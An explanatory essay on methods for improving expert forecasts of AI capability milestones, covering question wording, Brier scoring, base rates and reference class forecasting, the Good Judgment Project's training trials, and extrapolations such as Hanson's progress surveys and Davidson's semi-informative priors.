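# Methods for improving expert forecasts of AI capability milestones

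## What an AI milestone forecast is and how its accuracy is measured

An AI milestone is a stated level of AI capability that people can check has been reached, such as a score on a benchmark (a fixed set of test problems) or doing a task as well as a skilled person. A milestone forecast gives either the date when AI will reach that level or the probability that it will do so by a given date. Governments, companies and funders ask experts for such forecasts. Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala analysed 95 predictions about AI timelines and found the experts' forecasts indistinguishable from those of non-experts and from past predictions that had failed. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND review that language models drafted and human researchers checked, cites that analysis and adds that most older predictions had vague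 targets and that nobody tracked them systematically.

Researchers have proposed several ways to improve expert forecasts of AI milestones. An expert can start from how often similar things happened in the past, or extend a measured trend. Whoever asks the question can reword it, or get the expert to picture the event differently. No published randomised trial appears to have tried these methods on AI experts and then scored the forecasts against what happened, so much of the evidence comes from studies of other subjects and other forecasters. Judging that evidence requires a clear definition of a forecast and of what makes one better.

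### From a claim to a question

The forecast "AI will soon do research mathematics" can't be judged right or wrong because it doesn't specify which mathematics, how soon, or who decides. The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) asked a narrower question in its repeated survey, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP): what is the highest percentage accuracy that any AI model will have achieved on the FrontierMath benchmark by 1 January of 2026, 2028 and 2031? *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) includes the wording that panelists saw.

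The capability being forecast is solving original, unpublished problems that typically take expert mathematicians hours or days. The test covers the first three of FrontierMath's difficulty tiers and excludes the harder fourth tier, which was then in preparation. Epoch AI, the research organisation that developed the benchmark, judges the result, and someone at FRI confirms its figure. If Epoch AI publishes nothing credible, FRI decides with advice from at least three specialists in model evaluation who are not on the panel. FRI may also adjust or disqualify a score if a model has trained on the test problems. Panelists also received a baseline score of 19% of the problems solved, achieved by OpenAI's o4-mini, the best model as of 16 April 2025.

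Under one of LEAP's rules, if the test itself changes, FRI commissions a new evaluation on the problems as they stood in April 2025. In June 2026, Epoch AI released an update that addressed errors in 42% of the problems, according to its *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* (2026). If FRI can follow the rule, the answer for 2028 will come from the old set, including its errors.

A loosely worded prediction has no such rule. In Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026), a forecaster scores the predictions she made in mid-January. One was that AI systems would not get a paper into a top mathematics journal that year. She first decided that this prediction had clearly failed, but then found the case more ambiguous than she had assumed.

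The choice of judge can also change what a forecast number means. Another LEAP question described "slow", "moderate" and "rapid" AI progress and asked what percentage of panelists would choose each description at the end of 2030. Murphy and colleagues summarise the answers as the chance of each scenario, but a predicted share of panelists can differ from a probability. A panelist would answer 60% for "moderate" if they were sure that 60% of colleagues would choose it, or if they saw a 60% chance that everyone would choose it and a 40% chance that nobody would. Only in the second case can the answer be read as a probability about the state of AI. A critic on the Effective Altruism Forum, in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, adds that even the slow scenario assumes contested developments, such as household robots.

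Forecasters rely on baselines, which can become outdated before a survey closes. In spring 2026, LEAP asked about time horizons. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled human takes, that it completes at a stated success rate (here 80%). Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives the baseline as 1.5 hours when the survey launched on 20 April. On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR, which measures these horizons, added a model with a horizon of 3 hours 6 minutes.

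The harm done by an outdated figure is hard to estimate. A separate AI Digest survey of 421 forecasters used a baseline of $4.7 billion for the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, based partly on months-old numbers. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* calculates that tripling a more current baseline of about $6.4 billion, as the bolder respondents might have done, would have given $19.2 billion. The actual figure was $30.4 billion, so the old baseline explains only part of the miss.

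### Base rates, views and forecasters

A base rate is how often an outcome has occurred in a set of similar past cases, called the reference class. Forecasters take the outside view when they rely on those past cases, and the inside view when they reason from the details and causes of the case at hand.

Dan Mayland, a professional forecaster and co-author of the LEAP paper, discusses one forecasting question in the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*. The question was whether AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the Millennium Prize Problems, seven math problems that the Clay Mathematics Institute listed in 2000. Mathematicians have solved one of them. The interviewer suggests a base rate of one solution per 25 years, but Mayland objects that the problems are much older than the list, about a century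 old on average.

The estimate depends heavily on the period chosen. Seven problems over 25 years make 175 problem-years with one success, which implies about a 16% chance that at least one of the remaining six will be solved within five years. Seven problems over a century make 700 problem-years, and the chance drops to about 4%. (These percentages are simple arithmetic on the two counts, not Mayland's own figures, and they cover solutions found with or without AI.) Both counts are imperfect. The institute listed only problems that were still open in 2000, so the longer record could not contain an earlier success.

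Mayland's own probability for 2030 was 40%, far above either figure. The biggest influence on it was inside-view evidence from Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind and had said at the start of 2025 that a solution might be a year and a half away. Mayland's 2% for 2027 required no view about AI, because the institute's rules require two years to pass after publication before it recognises a solution.

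In the same interview, "base rate" also refers to the estimated 0.27% of American ride-hailing trips that self-driving cars provided in late 2024. That figure is a baseline in the sense used above, since it measures the present level of a quantity. A base rate would measure how often comparable technologies went on to spread quickly.

Domain experts and superforecasters supply most of the forecasts. Domain experts are chosen for their knowledge of the subject, and LEAP's 339 experts include highly cited AI scientists, economists, technical staff at leading AI companies and policy specialists. Superforecasters are generalists chosen for their record of accurate forecasts. Most of those on the LEAP panel finished in the top 2% for accuracy in some year of a tournament sponsored by IARPA, a research agency of the American intelligence community. They are skilled at the kind of question asked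 in that tournament. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* cites a 2015 paper by Barbara Mellers and colleagues in which superforecasters looking 300 days ahead told events that would happen from those that wouldn't as reliably as ordinary forecasters looking 60 days ahead. It is less clear whether this skill carries over to AI, and Sarma and colleagues see no empirical basis for weighting one kind of expertise against the other.

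### Scoring a forecast

The usual measure is the Brier score. For one question, the score is $(p-o)^2$, where $p$ is the stated probability and $o$ is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A forecaster's score is the average over all questions. Zero is perfect, 1 is the worst possible, and someone who says 50% every time gets exactly 0.25.

The AI Digest survey asked whether OpenAI would raise its rating of its models' chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risk from "medium" to "high" during 2025. The median forecast was 30%, and the answer was yes, so the score is $(0.30-1)^2 = 0.49$. A "no" would have given 0.09. On two similar questions, about cybersecurity and about models acting autonomously, the medians were 60% and 65%. Both answers were yes, for scores of 0.16 and 0.12. The average of the three scores is 0.26, slightly worse than the 0.25 from answering 50% every time,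 but three questions are too few to judge a forecaster by. A fourth question, on persuasion, has no score because OpenAI dropped the category.

Panelists answer LEAP's FrontierMath question with a percentage, so the Brier score applies only after someone sets a threshold that turns it into a yes-or-no question. Suppose a panelist's 25th-percentile forecast for the start of 2026 was 35%, meaning a 75% chance that the best score would be higher. Epoch AI gives the best score at the end of 2025 as 40.7%, which is above 35%, so the outcome is "yes" and the panelist's Brier score is 0.06. With a threshold of 45%, the outcome would have been "no". Thresholds have to be set in advance because anyone who sets them afterwards can largely choose which forecaster scores best.

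Calibration is the agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. When a well-calibrated forecaster gives events a 30% chance, about 30% of them happen. Checking this takes many resolved questions. EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026) describes an analysis of about a million resolved questions, in which forecasts on four platforms generally matched observed event rates but were systematically biased in some highly consequential areas. Forecasters of AI milestones have far fewer outcomes to check against. Sarma and colleagues warn that good calibration on short-term, well-specified questions, such as whether a model will score above 90% on a given test by next year, may not carry over to long-term, vague ones, such as when human-level general intelligence will arrive.

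### A shift is not a gain

An instruction that leads experts to raise all their probabilities by ten percentage points changes their forecasts but may not make them more accurate. Accuracy improves when forecasts score better against real outcomes, so a study that only compares forecasts before and after the instruction cannot detect an improvement.

Scoring the forecasts helps, but less than one might think. Take ten questions, with every forecast at 30%, and then raise every forecast to 40%. The mean Brier score depends on how many of the events happen:

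| Events that happen, out of ten | All forecasts at 30% | All forecasts at 40% |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.21 | 0.22 |
| 4 | 0.25 | 0.24 |
| 7 | 0.37 | 0.30 |

The higher forecasts look much better with seven events and slightly worse with three, but one more event than three is enough to reverse that result. The experts' knowledge of AI is the same in every row.

A little algebra explains the pattern. If a forecaster gives the same probability $p$ to every question and a fraction $f$ of the events happen, the mean score is

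$$(p-f)^2 + f(1-f).$$

The first term is the calibration error, and the second is the penalty for giving every question the same probability. Raising every forecast from 30% to 40% changes only the first term, and it lowers the total if more than 35% of the events happen. To get the total below $f(1-f)$, a forecaster has to give higher probabilities to the milestones that are reached than to those that aren't. In the three-event case, a forecaster who gave those three events 60% and the other seven 20% would have scored 0.08, compared with 0.21 for a perfectly calibrated forecaster who gave all ten the same probability.

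A method that only raises probabilities will appear to improve accuracy in a period of fast progress. On the three OpenAI questions, adding ten percentage points to each median forecast improves the average score from 0.26 to 0.17, without any analysis of risk levels. If forecasters' probabilities are consistently too low, raising them is a fair correction, but the evidence that they are too low must come from outside the period in which raising them improved scores.

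Questions outside AI are a useful check on whether a method improves accuracy or only makes forecasters expect more progress. In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament with superforecasters and domain experts. The institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that both groups underestimated AI progress and overestimated improvements in climate technology. An instruction to expect more from technology in general would have tended to improve the AI forecasts and worsen the climate technology forecasts. It also seems reasonable to require any proposed method to beat the crude rule of adding ten points to every forecast.

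### Milestones that arrive together

A difference in scores can also be due to luck. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best AI forecasting bots by 0.26 points per question on a head-to-head scale. The scores varied so much from question to question that two equally good teams would differ by at least this much about 93% of the time.

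The difficulty is worse for AI milestones because they tend to arrive together. One strong new model can pass a mathematics test, a programming test and a cybersecurity test in the same month. Epoch AI notes that scores on the five benchmarks in the AI Digest survey are quite correlated, perhaps because they reflect one underlying capability. If, for illustration, ten outcomes have a correlation of 0.5 with one another, their average carries about as much information as the average of $10/(1+9\times0.5)$ independent outcomes, which is fewer than two. The seven arrivals out of ten in the example above could therefore amount to little more than one observation, that AI advanced quickly that year.

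The correlation that Epoch AI describes is across models, but scoring depends on whether forecast errors on different questions coincide, and they don't always. In the same survey, the median forecast was 20 points too low for Cybench, a cybersecurity benchmark, and 7 points too high for SWE-bench Verified, a programming benchmark. Separate questions therefore add some information, though less than their number suggests, and there are few of them to begin with. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* counts 38 resolved questions out of the XPT's 172, and they cover nuclear weapons, bioweapons and energy as well as AI.

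People disagree about where a forecaster should start, and there are too few independent outcomes to settle the matter. Some would start from base rates and adjust them for the details of AI. Others would start from measured trends and close knowledge of the systems, because they think AI has few useful precedents. A third group would first examine how the question is worded, because the wording, or the mental picture it evokes, may change experts' answers before they consider any evidence.

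## The case for starting from base rates

In the 1970s the psychologist Daniel Kahneman joined a team in Israel that was writing a high-school curriculum on judgment and decision-making. As he later told the story, about a year into the work he asked every member to write down how long they would need to finish a draft. The answers ranged from 18 to 30 months. He then asked the team's curriculum expert how long comparable teams had taken from the same stage. The expert recalled that about 40% had never finished and that the others had needed seven to ten years. He also thought this team was slightly below average. The team carried on and finished eight years later.

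The expert knew the record of similar cases when he wrote down his estimate, yet it was as short as everyone else's. People who favour the outside view think experts normally behave this way. Someone absorbed in a case reasons from its plan, people and recent progress, and doesn't consult the record even if they know it well. On this view, a forecaster should look up the record before turning to the details.

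### Why the order matters

Dan Lovallo, a management scholar, developed the argument with Kahneman. Flyvbjerg, Garbuio and Lovallo (2009), in *Delusion and Deception in Large Infrastructure Projects*, link it to the planning fallacy, the tendency to underestimate a task's time and cost even when knowing that most similar tasks overran. In one experiment they cite, psychology students gave "realistic" predictions of when they would finish their honours theses. About 70% took longer than they had predicted. The theses took 55 days on average, 22 more than predicted, even though the researchers had asked for the predictions late in the year, when the students knew a lot about their progress.

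Anchoring makes things worse, because people tend to start from the first number they see and adjust too little. In another experiment, researchers gave experienced real estate brokers a booklet about a house and varied only the listing price, by up to 11% either way. Although the brokers visited the house and several others nearby, the listing price still affected their valuations, and they maintained afterwards that it had not.

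Forecasters usually anchor on a project's plan, and when they then allow for trouble, they probably allow too little. If they start instead from the record of similar past projects and adjust for the merits of the plan, they will probably also adjust too little, but their forecast will stay near that record, which defenders of the outside view consider safer.

In *Policy and Planning for Large Infrastructure Projects*, Flyvbjerg (2005) accepts that nobody can foresee the particular problems a new project will meet, but argues that experience with other projects can still be used to estimate the risk that some such problem will occur. Similarly, an AI researcher may be unable to name the obstacle that will delay a milestone but still be able to count how often earlier milestones came late.

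### Correcting a project estimate

Kahneman and his collaborator Amos Tversky proposed a way of making the correction in 1979, which Theising (2024), in *Distributional Reference Class Forecasting of Corporate Sales Growth With Multiple Reference Variables*, summarises:

1. Choose a set of similar past cases, the reference class.
2. Find out how the outcomes varied within that class.
3. Take the expert's own estimate for the case at hand, and assess how well such estimates have predicted outcomes before.
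4. Move the estimate towards the class average, a long way if such estimates have predicted badly and a short way if they have predicted well.

In the simplest version,

$$\text{corrected estimate} = m + r\,(e - m),$$

where $m$ is the class average, $e$ is the expert's estimate and $r$ is the correlation between past estimates and outcomes. If $r$ is 0, the forecaster uses the class average. If $r$ is 1, the expert's estimate stands.

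Bent Flyvbjerg, who studies the planning of large projects, applied this idea to infrastructure under the name reference class forecasting. His 2005 paper gives average cost overruns, after inflation, of 44.7% for 58 rail projects, 33.8% for 33 bridges and tunnels, and 20.4% for 167 roads. If a city budgets $1 billion for a new rail line, adding the average rail overrun gives about $1.45 billion.

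Suppose the engineers expect an overrun of only 10% because they have surveyed the ground thoroughly, and that past predictions of this kind had a correlation of 0.2 with actual overruns. The corrected overrun is $44.7 + 0.2 \times (10 - 44.7) = 37.8\%$, and the estimate drops to $1.38 billion. (The budget, the engineers and the correlation are invented; the average is Flyvbjerg's.) The engineers' knowledge counts only to the extent that such knowledge has predicted overruns before. Flyvbjerg and colleagues describe a simpler version that ignores the details of the project, which amounts to setting $r$ to 0.

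The answer also depends on the reference class. The average overrun across all 258 projects was about 28%, which would give the city an estimate of $1.28 billion. Flyvbjerg keeps the project types separate because the differences between them are statistically significant. Theising quotes Lovallo and Kahneman's 2003 remark that finding the right class "involves both art and science". The choice is even harder for AI milestones, which have few obvious precedents.

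On Flyvbjerg's figures, the correction would have made the estimates more accurate. The typical error of a rail estimate (the root-mean-square error, which combines the average overrun with the spread around it) was about 59% of the budget. Adding 44.7% to every budget removes the average error and leaves the spread, about 38%. For roads, the typical error falls only from 36% to 30%, because road budgets were less biased. These calculations overstate the benefit, since the correction comes from the same projects it is correcting. But Flyvbjerg found that overruns had stayed constant over the 70 years his data covered, so an average from the older projects should have worked fairly well on the newer ones.

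Flyvbjerg and colleagues go further and describe reference class forecasting as proven in public and private investment. The overrun figures alone can't show that. Planners who know that someone will add 45% to their budgets may submit lower ones, and contractors may find ways to spend the extra money. Adding the same percentage to every rail budget also doesn't help predict which line will overrun most.

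Theising tested reference classes against later outcomes in a different field, corporate sales growth. Using data on 21,808 American firms from 1950 to 2019, he forecast firms' sales growth from the record of similar firms and checked how well the forecast distributions matched what happened. Choosing similar firms by many characteristics, condensed into a few, improved the results by between 38% and 71%, depending on how far ahead he forecast. The test mainly compares ways of choosing a reference class, so it is better evidence that the choice matters than that the outside view beats an expert's judgment.

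Cost overruns in infrastructure are imperfect evidence that experts neglect base rates, because some planners understate costs on purpose to win approval. People answering a survey about AI milestones don't have that motive. The published budget for the Sydney Opera House was 7 million Australian dollars, and the building cost 102 million. The architect's son said that the published figure was an eighth of the real budget. Adding the average overrun of similar projects still corrects an estimate, whether or not it was honest.

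### The Good Judgment Project's training trials

Much better evidence comes from the forecasting tournament that IARPA ran from 2011 to 2015. The Good Judgment Project, one of five university-based teams, recruited thousands of volunteers and randomly assigned them to receive training or not. *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (Mellers, Ungar and colleagues, 2014) analysed the first two years, and *Developing expert political judgment* (Chang and colleagues, 2016) analysed all four.

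The project recruited volunteers through professional societies, research centres, alumni associations and blogs. They needed at least a bachelor's degree and had to complete about two hours of psychological and political tests. In the first two years, 83% were men, the average age was 36, and 64% had some postgraduate training. The project paid them for answering enough questions, regardless of how accurate they were, and showed them their scores. A typical question asked whether Silvio Berlusconi would leave office as Italy's prime minister before 1 January 2012. Volunteers gave a probability and could change it until the question closed.

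In the first year the project tried two kinds of training, each taking about 45 minutes at the start of the tournament:

- Probability training told forecasters to consider reference classes, to average estimates from models, polls and expert panels, and to extrapolate quantities that change continuously. It also warned them about overconfidence, the neglect of base rates, and confirmation bias (favouring evidence for what one already believes).
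- Scenario training told them to imagine more possible futures, question their assumptions, identify the main causes at work and avoid predicting too much change.

The control group answered the same questions without training. The project merged the two modules in the second year and added lessons on politics in the third, such as how to identify the powerful players and learn how institutions work. The training never took more than an hour.

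A later IARPA tournament asked whether North Korea would launch a medium-range or longer-range missile between June and September 2019, a question that illustrates the lesson on reference classes, or "comparison classes". *Forecasting the Accuracy of Forecasters from Properties of Forecasting Rationales* (Karvetski, Meinel and colleagues, 2022) contrasts two answers. One forecaster reasoned that Kim Jong Un goes to great lengths for attention when he feels ignored. Another noted that the last known launch of this kind was in 2017, which is a first step toward a base rate.

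The table gives the average Brier scores that Chang and colleagues report, with the number of forecasters in brackets. They used the original Brier score, which runs from 0 to 2. On yes-or-no questions, it is twice as large as the version defined earlier.

| Year | Untrained | Trained | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, probability training | 0.42 (152) | 0.38 (119) | 10% |
| 1, scenario training | 0.42 (152) | 0.38 (113) | 11% |
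| 2 | 0.39 (194) | 0.34 (205) | 12% |
| 3 | 0.34 (116) | 0.32 (97) | 6% |
| 4 | 0.38 (131) | 0.35 (102) | 7% |

(For year 4 the paper's text and its summary table attach the figures to opposite groups. The table above follows the summary table, which agrees with the improvement the paper claims.)

Trained forecasters outperformed untrained ones by a statistically significant but modest margin every year, roughly 0.01 to 0.025 on a scale from 0 to 1. If scores within each group followed a bell curve, a randomly chosen trained volunteer would have beaten an untrained one about 66% of the time in year 2, the best year, and about 58% of the time in year 4. The improvement was still worthwhile, since the training took only an hour.

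Chang and colleagues' analysis may have favoured the training because it counted only volunteers who attempted more than 30 questions. If the groups started out at about the same size, this rule removed more trained than untrained people in year 1, and the trained people who remained may have been unusually committed. But training also improved accuracy in Mellers and colleagues' comparison for that year, which, judging from the statistics they give, covers nearly all of the 1,593 people who made forecasts outside the prediction markets.

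They also found that training improved calibration and resolution (how well forecasts separate events that happen from events that don't), so it did more than shift every probability by the same amount.

Chang and colleagues scored all open forecasts day by day and found that the benefit lasted. The trained group was ahead at the start of the first tournament year and at its end, about eight months later, and the other three years showed the same pattern. Volunteers could reread the material during the year, so the result doesn't show that they remembered a single lesson for that long. The evidence is thinner for people new to the tournament. In years 2, 3 and 4, trained newcomers did 10%, 3% and 7% better than untrained newcomers, but the groups were small and none of the differences was statistically significant.

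Training also seems to have helped some people more than others. In year 2, it clearly helped volunteers who worked alone. In teams, trained forecasters did slightly worse than untrained ones in the first week of a question (0.40 against 0.38), better in the middle (0.28 against 0.32), and the same in the last week. Discussion with teammates may already have corrected some of the errors training targeted. If so, experts who argue about AI with well-informed colleagues might gain less from training than these volunteers did.

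### Which lesson did the work

The project randomised whole packages of lessons, so the trials show that the package worked but not which part was responsible. The scenario training makes it harder to credit base rates. Chang and colleagues found that it worked as well as the probability training, although it encouraged people to think about assumptions and causes, which is closer to the inside view.

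Defenders of base rates can reply that Mellers and colleagues found that probability training led to more accurate forecasts than scenario training in the same year. Their sample was larger and included people who worked in teams or saw other people's forecasts, whereas Chang and colleagues seem to have compared only people working alone. But the probability training covered more than base rates. Its first-year summary was the acronym CHAMP, in which C stood for comparison classes and H for historical trends. Forecasters who extrapolated trends, the main alternative to using base rates in AI forecasting, were therefore also following the training.

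To find out which lessons mattered, Chang and colleagues asked trained forecasters in year 4 to tick boxes showing which principles they had used. They compared the forecasts' scores, where lower is better, after adjusting for how everyone did on the same question. Forecasts with the comparison-class box ticked averaged 0.17, those with no box ticked averaged 0.37, and those from the control group averaged 0.49. When the researchers analysed all ten principles together, using comparison classes was the only one associated with significantly better accuracy.

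But the forecasters chose when to tick each box. Forecasts marked "post-mortem analysis" had by far the worst average, 1.04, probably because people write post-mortems after a forecast has gone wrong. Kokotajlo (2019), in *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project*, wonders whether selection also helped comparison classes, since questions with a good reference class may be easier.

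The adjustment for each question removes much of that worry, because it compares a forecast with other people's forecasts on the same question, but it doesn't account for differences between forecasters. A careful forecaster who looks up past cases may also read more news, update more often and avoid extreme probabilities, and any of those other habits could explain the better scores. The analysis also treated all explanations as independent, although each forecaster could write many, so the result is less certain than its p-value (below 0.001) suggests.

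Comparison classes were also used too rarely to explain the whole gain, at least as measured by the boxes forecasters ticked. Forecasters ticked the comparison-class box for 580 of 6,714 explanations, about 9%. If those 580 forecasts had been no better than the control group's average, the trained group's average would have been worse by about 0.03. So even if comparison classes caused all of the difference in those forecasts, they would account for only about a third of the 0.09 gap between the groups.

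Forecasters can use base rates without ticking a box to say so. Karvetski and colleagues, who include Mellers and Philip Tetlock from the original project, call the box-ticking evidence "far from decisive" and measured the practice directly. They trained a program to estimate the probability that an explanation used a comparison class, based on its wording. Across the four years of the Good Judgment Project, forecasters whose explanations scored higher tended to be more accurate, with a correlation of 0.32. In year 4 the correlation was 0.33, compared with 0.15 for the tick boxes. Among 485 paid online workers in the 2019 tournament, it was 0.18.

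This strengthens the case that good forecasters use comparison classes, and Karvetski and colleagues also found that training made people use them more. After accounting for the length of the explanation, though, the increase was only 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1. The program also relied on words such as "year", "last", "past" and "average", which are just as likely to appear in a description of a trend. A correlation of 0.32 means that the measure accounts for about a tenth of the variation in accuracy, and it does not show that using comparison classes improves accuracy.

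Defenders also make the more practical point that a forecaster can take the whole hour of training, so nobody needs to isolate which part of it works. That seems right, but it supports teaching base rates along with averaging, trends and warnings about bias. It gives much less support to a survey that only shows experts a base rate before asking for a date.

The trials also didn't compare people who started from base rates with people who started from the details, so they can't confirm that starting from base rates is better. According to Kokotajlo, Tetlock advises forecasters to begin with the outside view and then adjust for the inside view. This advice is based on the argument about anchoring and on what good forecasters appear to do.

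### Short questions and volunteer forecasters

In the tournament's first two years, questions stayed open for 102 days on average and 418 days at most. Many AI milestones are years away. Kokotajlo concedes that the tournament provides no direct evidence about forecasts that far ahead, and cites Tetlock's earlier finding that the accuracy of expert political forecasts declined toward chance by about five years out.

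He replies that the skill seems to be general. People who did well on questions about one region, format or length of time tended to do well on the others, and he concludes that forecasters should use the outside view far more than they naturally would. But the transfer was only among geopolitical and economic questions. Even in the more varied 2019 tournament, Karvetski and colleagues classify only 15 of 399 questions as being about technology, and their two examples concern a telecoms merger and a nuclear accident. A superforecaster whom Kokotajlo interviewed guessed that it is fairly easy to predict steady trends, such as the falling price of computing hardware, and very difficult to predict the appearance of new technologies.

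Many tournament questions also concerned events with an obvious track record. One asked in September 2011 whether a clash involving government forces would kill a civilian in the South or East China Sea by the end of the year. Mellers and colleagues report that their best forecasters began at roughly 20%, the rate of such events in four-month periods, and lowered the figure as the weeks passed. In December a Chinese fisherman killed a South Korean coast guard officer, and the trained teams scored worse than untrained people working alone, as can happen on a single question even when the method is sound. Base rates are harder to apply to a milestone that AI will pass only once, because the forecaster can't count past occurrences, as with clashes at sea, and has to decide what to count instead.

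The volunteers were well educated but mostly not specialists in the subjects of the questions. Training might help them by teaching them habits that specialists already have, or it might help specialists just as much, if they neglect the record as Kahneman's curriculum expert did. Defenders point out that specialists do not forecast especially well. According to Tetlock, whom Kokotajlo quotes, the Good Judgment Project was 25% or 30% more accurate than a prediction market of professional intelligence analysts who had access to classified information. But the project also picked its best forecasters, put them in teams and combined their answers statistically, so we can't tell from this comparison what an hour of training would have done for the analysts.

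Tetlock's earlier tournament, from 1987 to 2003, did use experts. Kokotajlo reports that all of them did worse than simple algorithms, and he treats this as strong evidence for the outside view. Those algorithms included formal statistical models and simple extrapolations of the trend in the case being forecast. But Flyvbjerg and colleagues list extrapolating current trends as an inside-view habit. The experts would have done better to follow a simple numerical rule, but the result doesn't show whether an AI forecaster's rule should be a base rate or a trend.

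## Which past cases count as a reference class for AI

Nobody has built human-level AI, so a forecaster who wants a base rate has to take one from something else. People have used the past pace of AI research, other ambitious technologies, and the time mathematicians take to settle well-known conjectures. Their answers range from a few decades to several centuries, and much of the disagreement comes from the choice of cases.

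### How far a field has come in twenty years

In *AI Progress Estimate*, the economist Robin Hanson asked people who had worked in one area of AI for twenty years how much of the distance from where the area stood back then to human-level ability it had since covered. Hanson had been an AI researcher from 1985 to 1993. At a 2012 conference on probability in AI, he guessed 5–10% for that area, with no noticeable acceleration, and the few veterans he asked there roughly agreed.

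Over the next five years, Hanson kept asking experts he met at talks and workshops. Melanie Mitchell said 5% for analogical reasoning, Murray Shanahan 10% for knowledge representation, and Claire Cardie 20% for natural language processing. Aaron Dollar put robotic grasping below 1%. Boi Faltings replied that programs for constraint satisfaction (finding values that meet a set of conditions, as in timetabling) had already surpassed human ability twenty years earlier. Hanson wanted the experts to judge each area as people had defined it at the start of the period, because anyone looking back can redefine an area to fit whatever went well.

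Turning an answer into a date requires the assumption that progress continues at the same pace. If an area covered a fraction $p$ of the distance in $T$ years, the rest will take

$$T\,\frac{1-p}{p}$$

more years. An answer of 5% over twenty years leaves 380 years to go, 10% leaves 180 and 20% leaves 80. Hanson concluded that human-level AI was probably at least a century away and perhaps many centuries. In AI Impacts' *Surveys on fractional progress towards HLAI* (the initials stand for human-level AI), the median extrapolation from his informal survey of about 15 experts is 372 years from 2020, or the year 2392. A single answer of 5% in 2012 gives the same figure, 380 years less the eight that had passed.

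Researchers who named a date directly expected human-level AI in thirty or forty years, but the answers Hanson got by asking about distance covered implied a longer wait. In *Are AI surveys seeing the inside view?*, Katja Grace (2015) lists possible reasons for the gap. Asking about distance covered may prompt the outside view, while asking for a date prompts the inside view, in which case the longer estimate may be better. Hanson might also have swayed people towards his own opinion in conversation, or happened to ask about slow subfields. Researchers might think progress in a few fast subfields is enough for human-level AI, or have reasons to expect acceleration. It is also possible that nobody can estimate such distances.

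A 2016 survey of machine learning researchers allowed a partial test. It asked how long they had worked in their area and how far the area had progressed in that time, as a fraction of the distance from where it was when they started to human-level performance. AI Impacts extrapolated 107 answers in the same way as Hanson's and got a median of 36 years from 2020. The survey's median direct forecast was also 36 years from 2020, so the form of the question can't be the main reason Hanson's figure was ten times as long.

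Experience seems to matter more. Answers from the eight respondents with at least twenty years in their area, who are most like Hanson's respondents, imply 142 years, while answers from the 69 with less than ten years' experience imply 24 years.

Both groups could have been describing the same history accurately. Suppose an area covered 5% of the distance in fifteen years and another 10% in the next five. A researcher who saw all twenty years would report 15%, and at that rate the rest would take 113 years. A colleague who arrived five years ago would report about 10.5% of the distance that remained when she started, and at that rate the rest would take 43 years. The length of each researcher's career determined their reference class, though neither chose it deliberately. In the survey, 67% of respondents did say that progress in their area was accelerating. However, the sample included only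 eight veterans, and AI Impacts doesn't compare their answers with their own direct forecasts, so a gap between the two may still exist among veterans.

For language, extrapolating at a constant pace has produced forecasts that now look much too late. Cardie's 2013 answer implies human-level language processing in about 2093. In 2016 Henry Kautz told Hanson that language had come 10% of the way in twenty years, which implies about 2196, though he had noticed a marked acceleration in the last five years. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports an autumn 2023 survey of researchers in which 81% of those asked thought it likely or very likely that some AI systems would be able to talk like a human expert on most topics by 2043. Hanson calls his method an outside view, but its only past case is AI itself, so a change in AI's pace of progress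 is enough to make the forecast wrong.

### A probability from years without success

In *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines* (2021), a report for the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, Tom Davidson tries to forecast artificial general intelligence (AGI) without relying on anyone's judgment of how far AI has come. AGI here means software that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, at no greater cost. Davidson imagines someone who went into isolation in 1956, when AI research began, and who learns every year how much effort has gone into the field and that it has still not produced AGI. He then asks what probability this person should give to AGI in the coming years.

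Laplace's rule of succession is an old answer to such questions. It assumes that each year is a trial with the same unknown chance of success, and that every value of that chance is equally likely before the first trial. After $n$ failures, the chance of success in the next trial is $1/(n+2)$. This is the same as adding two imaginary trials to the record, one success and one failure, and taking the fraction of successes.

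Laplace's rule of succession gives implausibly high early probabilities for AGI. Before any failures, it puts the chance of success in 1956 at 50% and the chance within the first ten years at 91%. Anyone who knows how ambitious research projects usually go would have given much lower odds.

Davidson keeps the imaginary success and adds more imaginary failures. Let $f$ be the chance that a sensible person would have given to success in the first year. One success in $1/f$ imaginary trials gives exactly that chance. After $n$ real failures there is still one success, now in $n + 1/f$ trials, so the chance in the next year is

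$$\frac{1}{n + 1/f}.$$

Laplace's rule is the special case $f = 1/2$. Davidson calls his version a semi-informative prior because $f$ is based on some information from past cases but none about how AI works or how well it is doing.

To get the probability over $m$ years, multiply the chances of failure in each year. The first is $(n + 1/f - 1)/(n + 1/f)$, and each later fraction has a top and bottom one larger, so almost everything cancels. What remains is

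$$P(\text{success within } m \text{ years}) = \frac{m}{n + 1/f + m - 1}.$$

Seventy years have passed since 1956. With $n = 70$ and $f = 1/300$, the ten-year probability is $10/379$, or about 2.6%. With $f = 1/50$, it is $10/129$, or about 7.8%.

Seventy failures cut the yearly chance from 1/50 to 1/120, but only from 1/300 to 1/370. The starting points differ by a factor of six and the results by a factor of three, because the same failures lower a high starting estimate proportionally more than a low one. Davidson concludes that "people have tried for decades and failed" is a weak argument against AGI arriving soon. Someone who always expected AGI to take centuries has learned little from the first seventy years, so a very low probability has to come from the choice of $f$.

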